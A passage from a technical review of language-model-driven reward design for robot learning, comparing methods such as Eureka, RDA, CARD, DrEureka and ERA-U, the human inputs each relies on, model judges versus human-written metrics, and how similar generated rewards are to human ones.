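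The package example shows an advantage of a model judge over a metric. The success test only checks that the box ends up within 0.1 metres of its destination, so it doesn't favour using hands over using the torso. The instruction does favour hands, and the judge could apply it without anyone writing code to detect them. But the preference still came from people. The benchmark has no written task descriptions, so Lee and colleagues wrote the instructions for its four tasks.

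The human-written success test also remains in RDA. The prompt includes the test in the environment code, along with an instruction to give a large bonus when the policy passes it. In both initial rewards that Lee and colleagues print, this bonus has a weight of 8, more than all the other weights combined. The judge receives the reward components, which show whether the simulator gave the bonus. For a robot that had to plug in a charger, GPT-5 graded the last subtask 0 and cited a success bonus that had stayed at zero. RDA does not rank policies by success rate, but its judge has access to much of the same information.

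Reward components can also mislead the judge if the generated code that computes them contains mistakes. In the package run, GPT-5 noted that the "hand contact" value never came close to 1 and inferred that the contact was not firm. But both reward programs printed for this task calculate that value from the distance between each hand and the centre of the box's rear face, not from force. Two palms planted firmly 20 centimetres to either side of the centre would score only about 0.5 in one program and 0.36 in the other, before any weighting. The values GPT-5 saw reached 0.53. The frames did show the robot leaning, though, and the run's reward may have worked differently, since its logged component names don't quite match either program.

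Lee and colleagues measured success with the benchmarks' own tests and with GPT-4.1's ratings of how well videos matched the instruction. They chose GPT-4.1 to reduce bias in favour of GPT-5's outputs.

| | RDA | Eureka | Human-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tabletop tasks: rating | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| 12 tabletop tasks: success | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 4 humanoid tasks: rating | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
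| 4 humanoid tasks: success | 0.42 | slightly higher | 0.08 |

On the humanoid tasks, RDA did better on the rating and Eureka on the success test, so each did better on the measure closest to its own feedback. The ratings would be more convincing if people had checked some of them, because two models from the same company may miss the same errors. The rating scale is also unclear. Lee and colleagues say they divided a score from 1 to 5 by 5, which would make 0.2 the lowest possible result, but they report 0.08 for the human-written reward on the package task.

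LEARN-Opt and RDA thus replace the metric inside the search but keep other human inputs, and both papers use human-written tests to evaluate the results.

| | LEARN-Opt | RDA |
|---|---|---|
| People write | The goal and a detailed system description | The instruction and environment code, including the success test |
| A model writes | Three metrics and the rewards | The subtasks, their grades and the rewards |
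| The winner is chosen by | A vote of the three metrics | The average subtask grade |
| The paper measures success by | A hand-written metric for each task | The benchmark's success test and another model's ratings |

### Fourteen methods in one framework

Each of these papers compares its own system with Eureka in its own setup, so differences in training code, models or prompts could explain some of the results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* addresses this with a shared code base called BIRD. A settings file describes each method, and methods that share a step run the same code for it.

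BIRD also classifies the methods by what ranks the candidates. Two of the 14 use no feedback from trained policies: the exhaustive search by Singh and colleagues and the template system by Yu, Gileadi and colleagues. The other 12 divide as follows.

| What ranks the candidates | Methods |
|---|---|
| A human-written benchmark measure | Eureka, DrEureka, REvolve, LIMEN, RF-Agent, R\*, ROSKA, LaRes |
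| Nothing, but the model sees benchmark results | CARD |
| A vision-language model's rating | RDA |
| A language model's choices between pairs | The Gran Turismo system |
| Nothing, but a person comments | Text2Reward |

For REvolve and the Gran Turismo system, this describes the versions that run without people. Of the four systems introduced here, RF-Agent explores rewards as a branching tree, and R\* swaps components between rewards. ROSKA starts each new policy partly from the best previous one, and LaRes trains a population of agents that share their experience.

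CARD still relies on a human test of success, although Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) say in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* that it needs neither human feedback nor a ground-truth reward. CARD saves runs from earlier policies and checks whether a new reward function scores successful runs higher per step than failed ones. If it doesn't, CARD skips the training and prompts the model for a better one. This saves computing time, but CARD needs the success test to sort the runs, so BIRD classifies it as supervised.

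For the main comparison, the researchers ran Eureka, RF-Agent, REvolve, R\*, CARD and RDA on 21 tasks from four benchmarks. Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward and also served as RDA's judge. Each search trained 40 policies, in five rounds of eight candidates, except for CARD, which writes one reward at a time and used only about a tenth as much training. Within each benchmark, every method used the same training algorithm.

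| Benchmark | Tasks | Measure for the final grade | Measure that supervised methods used for ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 10 for a robot arm, such as opening a drawer | Share of episodes that succeed | The same |
| MuJoCo | 5, such as hopping and balancing | Distance covered, time balanced or distance from a target | The reference reward |
| Assistax | 4 in which a robot helps a patient | Share of steps with the tool at its target and a contact-force condition met | The reference reward |
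| HumanoidBench | Walking and crawling | Forward speed; for crawling, also time spent in a tunnel | The reference reward |

On 11 of the 21 tasks, the supervised methods ranked policies by the reference reward rather than the final grade. The reference reward provides much more information than a success test, and Claude Opus 5 never saw its code.

REvolve did best on every benchmark except HumanoidBench, where RDA did best. No other method consistently beat another by more than the margin of error. RDA, the only one of the six methods without a human-written measure, was less consistent on Assistax and HumanoidBench. The researchers suggest that a model can easily detect whether a robot has pressed a button, but may not be able to judge whether it has washed a patient properly.

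The methods perform similarly, which is a reason to doubt the large gains that most of the individual papers report from their own additions. Even REvolve's lead is hard to explain, because neither a larger population of rewards nor a search split into separate groups clearly helped when the researchers added them to other methods.

### Thirty design choices

Those additions were part of an ablation study of 30 design choices. The researchers switched on one choice, or a few linked settings, at a time in Eureka, RDA and CARD, wherever it applied, and tested the result on nine tasks with five searches each. They divided each change in the benchmark score by the usual spread of scores on that task, so that they could average over tasks. Four choices clearly helped:

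- ranking candidates by task success
- giving the model a summary of the feedback
- keeping four turns of earlier conversation in the prompt
- judging each policy at the point in training where its own reward was highest

The last of these uses the generated reward to find the best point in a training run, which is one of the things Eureka uses F for. Taking the maximum of F over training, as Eureka does, showed no clear benefit.

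Several of the choices correspond to human inputs covered in earlier sections.

| Choice | Human input involved | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Rank candidates by task success | Success metric | Clearly helped |
| Include the value of F in the feedback | Success metric | Not clear |
| Give the metric a disguised name | Success metric | Not clear |
| Include the environment's source code | Environment context | Not clear |
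| Include reward-engineering tips | Prompt | Not clear |

Like the ICPL results, the first two rows suggest that F matters more for choosing the winner than for the numbers it adds to the feedback. A metric's name might also have given the model a hint about the goal, but any such hint had no clear effect.

An input with no clear effect may still be useful, because an average over nine tasks can miss a moderate benefit or one that appears only in some environments. The prompt without source code also still describes the environment, so this test doesn't show that the model can do without a list of variables. Feedback on individual reward components showed no clear benefit either, although Eureka's scores fell without it in 2023. The later study used different tasks and a much stronger model, and either difference could explain the conflicting results.

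The Eureka paper left open how well 80 first attempts would do against a search in rounds. In a separate experiment, researchers tested this by giving Eureka 80 candidates per task on the ten Meta-World tasks. A single round of 80 did about as well as five rounds of 16. The single round's average success rate was 0.01 higher (95% interval 0 to 0.02). Most of these tasks are easy for current models, but on the three hardest the single round was 0.04 ahead (interval −0.02 to 0.10).

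With a budget of only 16 candidates, spreading them over more rounds did help on three of the harder tasks, where a single round of 16 did worst. This is likely because feedback and a large number of attempts can substitute for each other. F has to pick the winner either way. Choosing one program out of 80 takes 6.3 bits, while making five choices out of 16 takes 20, so the single round of 80 got the same result with much less information from F.

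### Changing only what ranks the candidates

The closest thing to a controlled test of the human metric is a pair of new methods from the same study, ERA-U and ERA-S. ERA-U is unsupervised. It starts from RDA and makes five changes:

- The model writes down the idea behind a reward before writing the code.
- The loop judges each policy at the peak of its own reward.
- The judge gives a continuous score.
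- The judge receives data on the simulator's state as well as video frames.
- The previous winner stays in place until a new candidate beats it.

ERA-S differs from ERA-U only in how it ranks candidates. It uses a human-written measure, while ERA-U uses the model's rating of how fully the policy completed the task. The human-written measure is the success test on Meta-World and the reference reward on the other three benchmarks. Both methods use the model judge for feedback, so comparing them isolates the effect of how winners are chosen.

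The researchers ranked all the methods with a system like the Elo ratings described earlier. Within each task, they paired every search by one method with every search by another, and the search with the higher benchmark score won. Over all 21 tasks, ERA-S came first and ERA-U second. The 95% intervals of ERA-S and REvolve, the best earlier supervised method, do not overlap, and neither do those of ERA-U and RDA.

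*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* also states that ERA-U, which never sees the benchmark score during a search, ranks above every earlier supervised method except REvolve. ERA-U is second overall, so the exception presumably means that its lead over REvolve is within the margin of error. The top two places stayed the same when the researchers left out the tasks they had used during development.

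Ratings of this kind are based on the number of wins, not their size. The results for individual tasks are more mixed. Every method got the maximum score for balancing a pole, which leaves 20 tasks for comparison.

| Method with the highest average score | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| ERA-S | 9 |
| ERA-U | 3 |
| ERA-S and ERA-U tied (HumanoidBench walking) | 1 |
| RDA | 2 |
| REvolve | 2 |
| RF-Agent | 2 |
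| Eureka | 1 |

These results suggest that a human metric still helps to choose between rewards, but that a well-designed loop with a model judge can make up for its absence. ERA-U ranked above Eureka, RF-Agent and R\* with the same number of training runs, even though those three had a human-written metric. This is strong evidence that the search doesn't need somebody to write F for every task.

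ERA-U's results are weaker evidence that the search can work without human specifications. ERA-U receives a task description and the environment's full source code apart from the reference reward, and its developers used benchmark scores to choose its design. All four benchmarks are public, so Claude Opus 5 may also have learned about their tasks, and perhaps their rewards, during its own training. A company with a new robot and task would not have that advantage.

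The comparison on Assistax differs slightly from the others because the training program evaluates a policy only once, at the end, so neither ERA method could pick out the peak of its own reward. The Assistax tasks are also where a wrong judgement could do the most harm.

### What the judge cannot see

One Assistax task is to scratch a patient's itch. A policy scored well on the reference reward even though at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The reference reward includes terms for contact force, but they did not prevent this. The policy did score badly on a separate Assistax reward that people had written to represent patients' preferences. Video of a tool touching an arm gives little sign of the force. A measure that reads the simulator's state can catch dangerous force, but only if someone has included a term for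 it and weighted that term heavily enough.

Speed is another problem because a single frame cannot show how fast a robot is moving. The judge in these experiments saw 20 frames per run, or about one every 50 steps in a 1,000-step episode, so it could miss a short blow or a brief loss of balance. Some camera angles also hid the outcome of a task, but the judge scored those clips anyway. People noticed the problem when they looked at the videos.

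The judge's errors were largest for good policies. On policies with high benchmark scores, Claude Opus 5's completion ratings differed from the score by about 0.42 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the ratings of people watching the videos differed by about 0.23. The model did as well as people on poor policies and slightly better on middling ones. The researchers worry that a search guided by such a judge will stop improving once its policies are fairly good.

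How much the judge's errors affect the search would depend on whether they vary between policies. If the judge rated every good policy 0.4 too low, the ranking would not change and the search would still pick the best policy. If its errors varied from one policy to the next, the search would often pick the wrong one. An average difference doesn't distinguish between these cases. ERA-U's second place suggests that the ranking is good enough to be useful on most of these tasks.

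An obvious remedy is to give the judge numbers as well as pictures, which the researchers recommend for goals such as speed. ERA-U includes this change along with four others, but the researchers didn't test it separately, so its contribution is unknown. The best direct evidence is from Gran Turismo, where the model agreed with people more often when it had driving data as well as video.

A judge could detect a force of 3 kilonewtons from state data if the simulator records the force and the prompt includes it. The judge would also need a standard for how much force is too much. A model may well be able to supply a sensible limit for a patient's arm, but other limits depend on what somebody wants. LEARN-Opt's description of the cabinet lists the drawer's speed, so its planner could propose a metric that favours gentle opening, but its one-line goal doesn't specify that the drawer should open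 gently.

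## Human choices in training and in developing the method

Researchers also decide how to train the policies and how to build the loop. Neither decision appears in the usual diagram of reward design, but both can determine whether a generated reward works.

### Pen spinning

Eureka's best-known demonstration is a simulated five-fingered hand that twirls a pen. NVIDIA announced that the hand could do this "for the first time as well as a human can". A language model wrote the reward, and people designed most of the rest.

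Ma and colleagues started from the benchmark task in which the hand turns a cube to a target orientation. They replaced the cube with a pen, left the physics alone and trained the hand in two stages:

1. The hand turns the pen to a random target pose. When it gets close enough, the simulator draws another random pose. Eureka searched for a reward for this task, and a policy trained on the best reward it found.
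2. Training continues from that policy with the same reward, but the targets now follow a fixed sequence of poses. Reaching every pose in the sequence completes one cycle of the trick, and then the sequence starts again.

The model wrote its reward for random targets, so nothing in the code is about spinning. The list of poses, which people wrote, entirely defines the trick. Ma and colleagues also trained the hand to spin the pen in other patterns, each of which needs its own list.

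Humans also devised the two-stage curriculum, in which the policy first practised random poses and then trained on the fixed sequence. With both stages, the hand spun the pen many times in a row. Policies trained on only one of the stages never completed a cycle. All three policies used the same Eureka reward, so the difference came from the curriculum.

The Eureka paper presents pen spinning as a task that manual reward engineering could not previously solve. The obvious way to test whether the task needs Eureka's reward would be to train with the benchmark's human-written reward in the same two stages, since that function already rewards turning an object to a target. Ma and colleagues report no such run, so Eureka's reward was clearly sufficient for pen spinning, but it is unclear whether it was necessary.

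Some of the same researchers later also tried to automate this kind of planning. In *Environment Curriculum Generation via Large Language Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues have a language model write code for a series of increasingly difficult training environments. They say designing such a series normally takes significant expertise, and people have to repeat the work for every new domain.

### Settings tuned for somebody else's reward

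A learning algorithm has settings, such as how much to change the policy after each batch of experience. Poor settings can make a good reward look useless. Ma and colleagues used a standard algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), with the settings that came with each benchmark task. The benchmarks' developers had tuned these settings for the human-written rewards.

Careful tuning is unlikely to explain Eureka's results, because the training settings were borrowed from the human baseline and favoured it. On the two-handed tasks, learning was less smooth with Eureka's rewards than with the human ones, and Ma and colleagues suggest that these settings were the reason.

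This handicap is smaller than it seems, however, because Eureka's search ran under the same settings and kept the rewards that worked, so it could fit its rewards to those settings. Eureka also still relied on the tuning. For a new robot, someone would have to find settings under which a policy can learn from at least some of the candidate rewards.

Setting up the training algorithm may not take much work. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* left PPO at its library's default settings for the robot-arm and MuJoCo tasks, and most searches on the robot-arm tasks still did well. This modest setup was deliberate, because a stronger algorithm solves several of the robot-arm tasks under almost any reasonable reward, which would hide the differences between the methods being compared. How much a well-designed reward matters therefore depends partly on the choice of algorithm.

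### DrEureka: from simulation to a real robot

The pen spinning was done only in simulation. *Lessons from Learning to Spin "Pens"* (2024) describes an attempt to spin pen-like objects with a real robot hand. The researchers first trained a policy in simulation, using information that a real hand would not have. They then tried to turn it into a policy that relies on the hand's own sensors, but the gap between simulation and reality was too large.

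*DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) extends Eureka to deal with the gap between simulation and the real world. A common remedy is domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's physics during training so that the policy learns to cope with conditions that don't quite match the simulation. DrEureka has GPT-4 decide which quantities to vary and by how much, as well as write the reward. People still set the standard at most steps of the pipeline, although the paper calls it free of human intervention.

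| Step | What happens | Who or what judges |
|---|---|---|
| Reward search | GPT-4 writes rewards from a task description and a safety instruction | A hand-written F, in simulation |
| Physics ranges | A script changes one physical quantity at a time and reruns the trained policy | A success test set in advance |
| Randomisation | GPT-4 writes 16 sets of ranges, and policies train on each | Nobody; all 16 go forward |
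| Deployment | People run the policies on the real robot | People, by measuring speed and distance |

In the main test, a four-legged robot was meant to walk at 2 metres per second. It can go faster, but Ma and colleagues chose this speed to balance difficulty and safety. F is highest when the robot moves at exactly the target speed, and it has the same formula as the main term in the human-written reward, apart from a constant factor. F also matches the main term in this way in the second task, in which a robot hand rotates a cube. In both tasks, the human-written reward, which GPT-4 does not see, partly defines success.

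#### The safety instruction

The safety instruction for the walking robot is quite specific. It asks for a steady torso at a height of about 0.34, held level, with smooth leg movements that stay away from the limits of the joints. GPT-4's final reward was

R = e^(−|v − 2|) × e^(−5|h − 0.34|) × e^(−5t) × L × e^(−0.1a)

where v is forward speed, h is torso height, t measures tilt, a is the change in the robot's commands since the last step, and L is 1 if every joint is within its limits and 0 otherwise. Each of the five factors corresponds to a phrase in the prompt. People therefore chose what the reward should measure, and even the 0.34.

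GPT-4 set the other numbers and multiplied the factors together. A very low value for any factor therefore removes most of the reward, so the robot can't make up for bad posture by walking at the right speed. The human-written reward adds up 12 terms. It also needed a curriculum that gradually raised the target speed, and the robot made little progress without that curriculum. GPT-4's reward needed no curriculum, which in this case removed a human choice from training.

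To test the instruction, Ma and colleagues ran the reward search with and without it and trained both policies without domain randomisation.

| | Speed in simulation (m/s) | Speed on the real robot (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| With the safety instruction | 1.70 | 1.21 |
| Without it | 1.83 | 0 |

Without the instruction, the simulated robot dragged its hip and three of its feet along the ground, and the real robot fell on its face at the starting line.

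F would have selected the wrong policy, because its value is about 0.89 per step at a steady 1.83 metres per second, compared with 0.70 at 1.70 metres per second. The instruction helps because it changes which rewards GPT-4 proposes, so the candidates compared using F already contain safety terms. The description played a different role in Eureka's door tasks, where selection by F could override it.

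The instruction mixes know-how with value information. A level torso may simply make a gait work outside the simulator. But the prompt for a third task, in which the robot balances on a yoga ball, reflects a human judgment that the hardware matters more than the score. It includes instructions for GPT-4 to put safety, robustness and feasibility ahead of performance, and to penalise jittery actions that may burn out the motors.

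#### Finding workable physics

The next step is to find conditions under which the trained policy still works. A script varies one quantity, such as gravity or the weight the robot carries, while the others stay at their defaults. A value counts as workable if the policy passes the success test. For the walking robot, the search began with changes in gravity of up to 10 metres per second squared in either direction and narrowed this to 1. GPT-4 then chose 0.2, explaining that small changes could stand for minor slopes.

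These tested limits were essential. When GPT-4 had only the names of the quantities, 15 of the 16 resulting policies were jerky and dangerous, and many immediately tripped the robot's motor protection. The average speed was 0.09 metres per second, compared with 0.98 for ranges drawn at random from within the tested limits and 1.66 for GPT-4's ranges within the same limits. The model's knowledge of physics helped, but only after the search had ruled out the extreme values.

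For the yoga ball, people also told GPT-4 where the simulator was wrong. They explained in the prompt that the simulated ball is rigid, while the real one is hollow, bouncy and deformable. A model could not have learned the real ball's properties from the simulator's code alone.

#### Choosing on the real robot

DrEureka has no automatic way to pick the best of its 16 configurations, which Ma and colleagues list as a limitation. The policies train under different physics, so their simulation scores are hard to compare. The researchers therefore ran all the policies on the real robot, on a 5-metre track in the lab.

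| | DrEureka, best of 16 | DrEureka, average | Human-designed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking speed (m/s) | 1.83 | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Cube rotation in 20 seconds (radians) | 9.39 | 4.67 | 3.24 |

For walking, the choice matters little, because even the average configuration beat the human design. In the cube task, the best configuration turned the cube twice as far as the average one. The average policy also dropped the cube after about 16 seconds, while the human-designed policy held it for the full 20. Getting the best result requires testing the policies on a real hand and measuring their performance, as F does in simulation.

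A person also took part physically in the yoga-ball test, holding the robot on a leash in place of a fixed pole and taking care not to pull upwards. The robot stayed on the ball for an average of 15 seconds in the lab.

### How benchmark scores shaped ERA-U

The development of ERA-U, the method that ranked second overall, shows how a human metric can influence a method before any search begins. Its developers started from RDA and tried 24 configurations on four robot-arm tasks: picking up and placing an object, pushing one, inserting a peg and opening a drawer. Within each search, only the model judge ranked the candidates, but the developers compared the configurations by their success rates on the benchmark.

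The table gives five of the 24. The gain is the difference from RDA in average success rate, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Configuration | Main feature tested | Gain over RDA (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | A check of each reward against expert demonstrations | 0.13 (0.02 to 0.23) |
| 16 | Combining parts of the best earlier rewards | 0.15 (0.00 to 0.28) |
| 20 | Writing down the idea behind a reward before the code | 0.13 (−0.01 to 0.25) |
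| 22 | Configuration 20 without the demonstrations | 0.01 (−0.11 to 0.12) |
| 24 (ERA-U) | Judging each policy at the peak of its own reward | 0.21 (0.11 to 0.32) |

The researchers could not choose which configuration to build on from the scores alone because the intervals overlap so much. They say they used judgment. For example, they kept configuration 20 over configuration 16 because some related methods had failed badly on individual runs.

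For most of the process, the researchers also used demonstrations, the older way of conveying what people want. The simulator comes with a scripted expert for each task, and the check tested whether a new reward scored this expert higher than a random policy. It rejected none of about 600 rewards, so the researchers dropped it. The gain then fell from 0.13 to 0.01. This may be noise, but the model had also been shown how each reward scored the expert, and that information may have helped even though the check never rejected a reward.

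The last step added the new way of judging policies, but it also restored the full number of training runs and no longer ended runs early. Any of these changes could account for the jump to 0.21. The researchers stopped there because the result was good, and stopping for that reason tends to exaggerate a gain on the tasks used to measure it.

The recipe needs to be tested on tasks that were not used to develop it, and the evidence so far is encouraging. ERA-S and ERA-U kept the top two places when the comparison excluded the four development tasks, and also when it excluded three more that the researchers had used while developing the method. The ERA-S result is further evidence, since ERA-S had no tuning of its own.

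The separation is not quite complete. One of ERA-U's changes, judging a policy at the peak of its own reward, had also helped most clearly in the study of 30 design choices. That study used four tasks that stayed in the final comparison: opening a window, closing one, hopping, and moving a simple arm to a target. Without them, ten tasks remain, on one of which every method got the maximum score. But six of the ten involve humanoids or robots that assist patients, which have little in common with pushing a block. A recipe that only exploited quirks of the four development tasks would probably not have performed so well.

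The benchmark mostly contributed know-how here, in the form of lessons about when to trust a model's judgement. The researchers learned these by checking results against success tests that people had written, much as LEARN-Opt's developers used hand-written metrics to decide how many votes to count. Choosing one recipe out of 24 takes at most 4.6 bits, and the same recipe is used for every task, so it can't contain a definition of an open drawer or a clean patient.

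Anyone who applies the recipe to a domain unlike those tested would still need some human standard to check whether it works there. The researchers had a small version of this problem when they found that some of their task descriptions were inaccurate, because a model judge that follows an inaccurate description will approve the wrong behaviour.

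## What the language model contributes

People supply the goal, the variables and usually a test of success. Turning these into a reward function requires choosing which variables matter, what the robot should do first, what to penalise and how much each part should count. Language models now do all of this in one attempt, often sensibly.

### Two rewards for pushing blocks

In one of Eureka's two-handed tasks, the hands push two blocks to separate goals. Ma and colleagues print the human-written reward for this task next to one that Eureka generated. The human reward comes to

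R = 7.4 − f_L − f_R − 5(d_L + d_R)

where d_L and d_R are the distances of the left and right blocks from their goals. Each f adds up the distances from one hand's five fingertips to its block. Eureka's reward is

R = ¼(e^(−0.5a_L) + e^(−0.5a_R)) + ¼(e^(−0.1h_L) + e^(−0.1h_R))

where a_L and a_R are an object's distances from the left and right goals, and h_L and h_R are its distances from the two hands.

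| | Human reward | Eureka's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | Ten fingertips, two blocks, two goals | Two hands, one object, two goals |
| Intermediate step | Bring the fingertips to the blocks | Bring the hands to the object |
| Penalties | Computes one for large actions but never uses it | None |
| Weights | Moving a block counts as much as moving all five fingertips the same distance | At short range, moving the object counts about five times as much as moving a hand |

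Both rewards follow the same plan, which is to reach the block and then push it. This plan was already in the task description, which calls for both hands "to reach and push the block". The model turned the phrase into working code, with a suitable variable for each step and more weight on the result than on the approach.

It also made the mistake of measuring a single object position against both goals, with no term for the second of the task's two blocks. If the goals were half a metre apart, an object halfway between them would earn almost as much per step for its position (0.441) as one at either goal (0.445). The success metric F gives half a point for delivering only the left block, so a search could keep a reward like this even if the right block never moved.

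The human code is untidy too. One of its comments lists terms for orientation, large actions, success and dropping the object, but the formula includes none of them. Ma and colleagues see the many disabled lines as signs of trial and error. They don't say which round Eureka's version came from, so it may not be a first draft.

### What changes after the first draft

In another example, where a hand turns an object, the model's first draft used the right variables, but the correct sign and the weights came from revision. The first reward had one term for rotation and one for the distance from the object to the nearest fingertip. This reward increased with the distance, which encouraged the hand to keep its fingers away. Later versions rewarded closeness instead, sharpened the rotation term, penalised fast spinning and weighted the three terms 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

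Language models get the scale of rewards wrong often enough that some systems check for this before training. *PCGRLLM* (Baek, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses generated rewards to train agents that build game levels from a short story. It first runs a random agent for one episode and shows the language model the resulting rewards, so that the model can correct values that are too large or vary too little.

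*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports diminishing returns from extra rounds of revision with current models. The researchers think this is because most generated rewards are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly tune the weights. There was more to revise in 2023, when Eureka's first-round rewards were worse than the human ones on average and overtook them only in later rounds.

### Measuring the distance to the human reward

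The same researchers also measured how similar generated rewards are to the benchmarks' reference rewards. Comparing the raw numbers can mislead, because rewards with very different values can encourage the same behaviour. Doubling every reward doesn't change what an agent should do, and neither does potential shaping, which rewards the agent for changes in a potential like the one in the humanoid's code.

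Suppose a robot arm earns a point for every centimetre its hand moves towards a drawer handle and loses a point for every centimetre it moves away. Going back and forth earns nothing overall, so the points don't change which behaviour is best, though they may help the arm learn it faster. If later rewards count for less, the points need a small correction for this to hold.

EPIC distance removes such shaping from both rewards. It then takes the correlation ρ between them over a sample of steps and converts it to a distance:

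D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

Two rewards that differ only in scale and shaping have a distance of 0. Unrelated rewards have a correlation of 0, which gives a distance of about 0.7. The researchers sampled 1,024 steps from policies that already did each task well, and ran ten searches per task with each of four methods.

| Rewards | Ten Meta-World robot-arm tasks | Four MuJoCo tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka, RDA and CARD | About 0.2 | 0.3 to 0.45 |
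| Gran Turismo system | About 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.45 |
| Random rewards | 0.65 | 0.74 |

A distance of 0.2 corresponds to a correlation of 0.92, and 0.45 to about 0.6. The generated rewards were therefore much closer to the human ones than expected by chance, and very close on the robot-arm tasks.

Further rounds generally did not bring them closer. On Meta-World, every method's average distance rose slightly over five rounds, by at most 0.06. The distance rose significantly in ten of the 40 combinations of method and task and fell significantly in one. On MuJoCo, Eureka and RDA also moved farther away, and the Gran Turismo system stayed at about the same distance. Only CARD moved closer, mainly on two tasks where its first rewards had been little better than random.

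A reward's distance did not predict its benchmark score either. The rank correlation between the two was −0.08 on Meta-World and 0.08 on MuJoCo, although it reached 0.4 or −0.4 on some individual tasks.

These results suggest that the first draft mostly settles which outcomes should get more reward, and the search finds a version the agent can learn from. This fits two earlier findings. All of the about 600 candidate rewards that were checked scored an expert higher than a random policy, and a single round of 80 drafts did about as well as five rounds of 16.

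EPIC distance unsurprisingly fails to predict scores, since it deliberately ignores shaping, which can decide whether an agent learns anything. The sample also consists of competent behaviour. When an arm opens a drawer successfully, its hand approaches the handle and then the drawer slides out, so almost any sensible reward rises. Two rewards could agree on these steps and differ greatly on the flailing of an untrained arm. A distance of 0.2 is therefore good evidence that the model's reward captures the task, but weaker evidence that the model can match an expert's shaping. Measuring the distance between the reference reward and a very simple hand-written one would show how impressive 0.2 is.

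### Why earlier studies found weak correlations

Ma and colleagues compared Eureka's rewards with human ones on the nine Isaac Gym tasks. Most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the human ones but still outperformed them. The correlations were lower on harder tasks, and a few were negative. They conclude that Eureka can discover new principles of reward design that may go against human intuition.

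*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* similarly describes its rewards as relatively novel compared with those of GT Sophy, the expert-designed racing agent. A reward's correlation with GT Sophy's reward was only weakly related to how well the agent trained on it placed in races (a correlation of −0.177).

These findings seem to conflict with the EPIC results, but the three studies measured different things.

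| | Eureka | Gran Turismo | EPIC analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps compared | A whole training run on the generated reward | Races by one agent at many stages of training | Competent behaviour only |
| Potential shaping removed | No | No | Yes |
| Weights adjusted to fit | No | Reported with and without | No |

The first two studies include clumsy behaviour from early in training, when shaping terms have the most effect and rewards can differ most. They also used older models and different tasks. These differences could produce weaker correlations even if the rewards specified the same goal.

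The drawer reward described at the start shows how misleading a plain correlation can be. The human reward has terms for the same three things, yet the correlation between the two rewards is −0.30. Eureka's exponential term for opening the drawer is much larger than its other terms, so the correlation depends mostly on the steps when the drawer is pulled far out and hardly on how similar the other terms are.

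The other negative example that Ma and colleagues print, for a hand turning an object, looks more like a coding mistake than a new principle. Simulators store an orientation as four numbers, and two different sets of four describe every orientation. Depending on which set is used, the reward's rotation term gives an object exactly on target either the same credit as an object half a turn away or about 65% more. The reward still beat the human one, with a normalised score of 1.45. According to Field and colleagues, Eureka adds a fixed success bonus to every reward, and that bonus may have helped here.

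The Gran Turismo researchers also checked which terms appeared in 200 generated rewards. All had terms for progress, collisions and leaving the track, 91% had one for smooth driving, and 59% had one for clean overtaking. GT Sophy's reward has similar terms. The task description mentions winning, rules and sportsmanship, but not smoothness, so the model or the person commenting between rounds must have added it. The 200 rewards come from all four rounds, so the percentages don't show how common these terms were in the first drafts.

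The generated rewards were even more similar to one another. When the researchers adjusted each reward's weights to match the best one, the average correlation was almost 1. This suggests that the searches kept finding the same components and differed mainly in how they weighted them.

Getting the weights right could therefore be most of the remaining work. The researchers tested this on two searches that had gone badly. They reweighted each search's final reward to correlate almost perfectly with the best one, then trained new agents. This worked for one search. In the other, the new agent placed better in races than before but had more collisions. A likely reason is that collisions take up few steps in a race, so they hardly affect the correlation, even though they can decide whether an agent meets the conduct limits.

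### Could the model be remembering?

The benchmarks and their reward code are public, so a model may have seen that code during training. Ma and colleagues argue that this is unlikely for Eureka because both of its benchmarks came out around or after September 2021, when GPT-4's training data ended.

This argument is strongest for the two-handed tasks, which date from 2022. The paper introducing Isaac Gym appeared in August 2021, and some of its tasks, such as balancing a pole or making a humanoid run, are versions of much older ones. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that many of these tasks were already common in research, and ran the correlation test partly to check whether Eureka's rewards were human rewards with superficial changes. The argument does not apply to their extra test on the MuJoCo humanoid, because that simulator's tasks had been public since 2016.

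Correlations were lower on tasks that are less common in the research literature, as we would expect if the model were recalling rewards it had seen. But those tasks are also more complex, and there are more reasonable ways to write a reward for a complicated robot than for balancing a pole.

In the experiment with human comments, the humanoid rewards share 16 parameters, which probably came from the prompt. Otherwise, GPT-4 must have recalled part of the simulator's own reward code.

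*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* warns that information about its tasks may have leaked into the models, which could partly explain why their rewards were close to the reference rewards on Meta-World. However, simple recall does not explain the pattern well. The MuJoCo tasks are older than Meta-World and have simpler rewards, typically forward speed minus a small penalty for effort. If the models were relying on recall, their rewards should be closest to the reference on MuJoCo, but they were further from it there than on Meta-World. A model could still have memorized a reward and written a different one.

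Perfectly recalling the human reward would only match it, so recall alone can't explain rewards that beat it, though it could provide a good starting point. The model can also write rewards without a known answer to recall. In Gran Turismo, it wrote rewards for racing in reverse and for drifting, which nobody had previously tried to teach an agent in that game, although a person commented between rounds. A more direct test of memory would be to change a familiar task so that the published reward becomes wrong.

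### Stronger and weaker models

If the model's knowledge matters, a stronger model should write better rewards, and some evidence suggests that it does. When Ma and colleagues ran Eureka with GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4, performance fell, though the rewards still matched or beat human-written ones on most Isaac Gym tasks. In Wang and colleagues' grid puzzles, Claude Opus 5's first attempts did better than those of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 with the same prompt.

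But the prompt can matter more than the model. For the touch-sensing hand, all five models failed with the original prompt and succeeded with the improved one.

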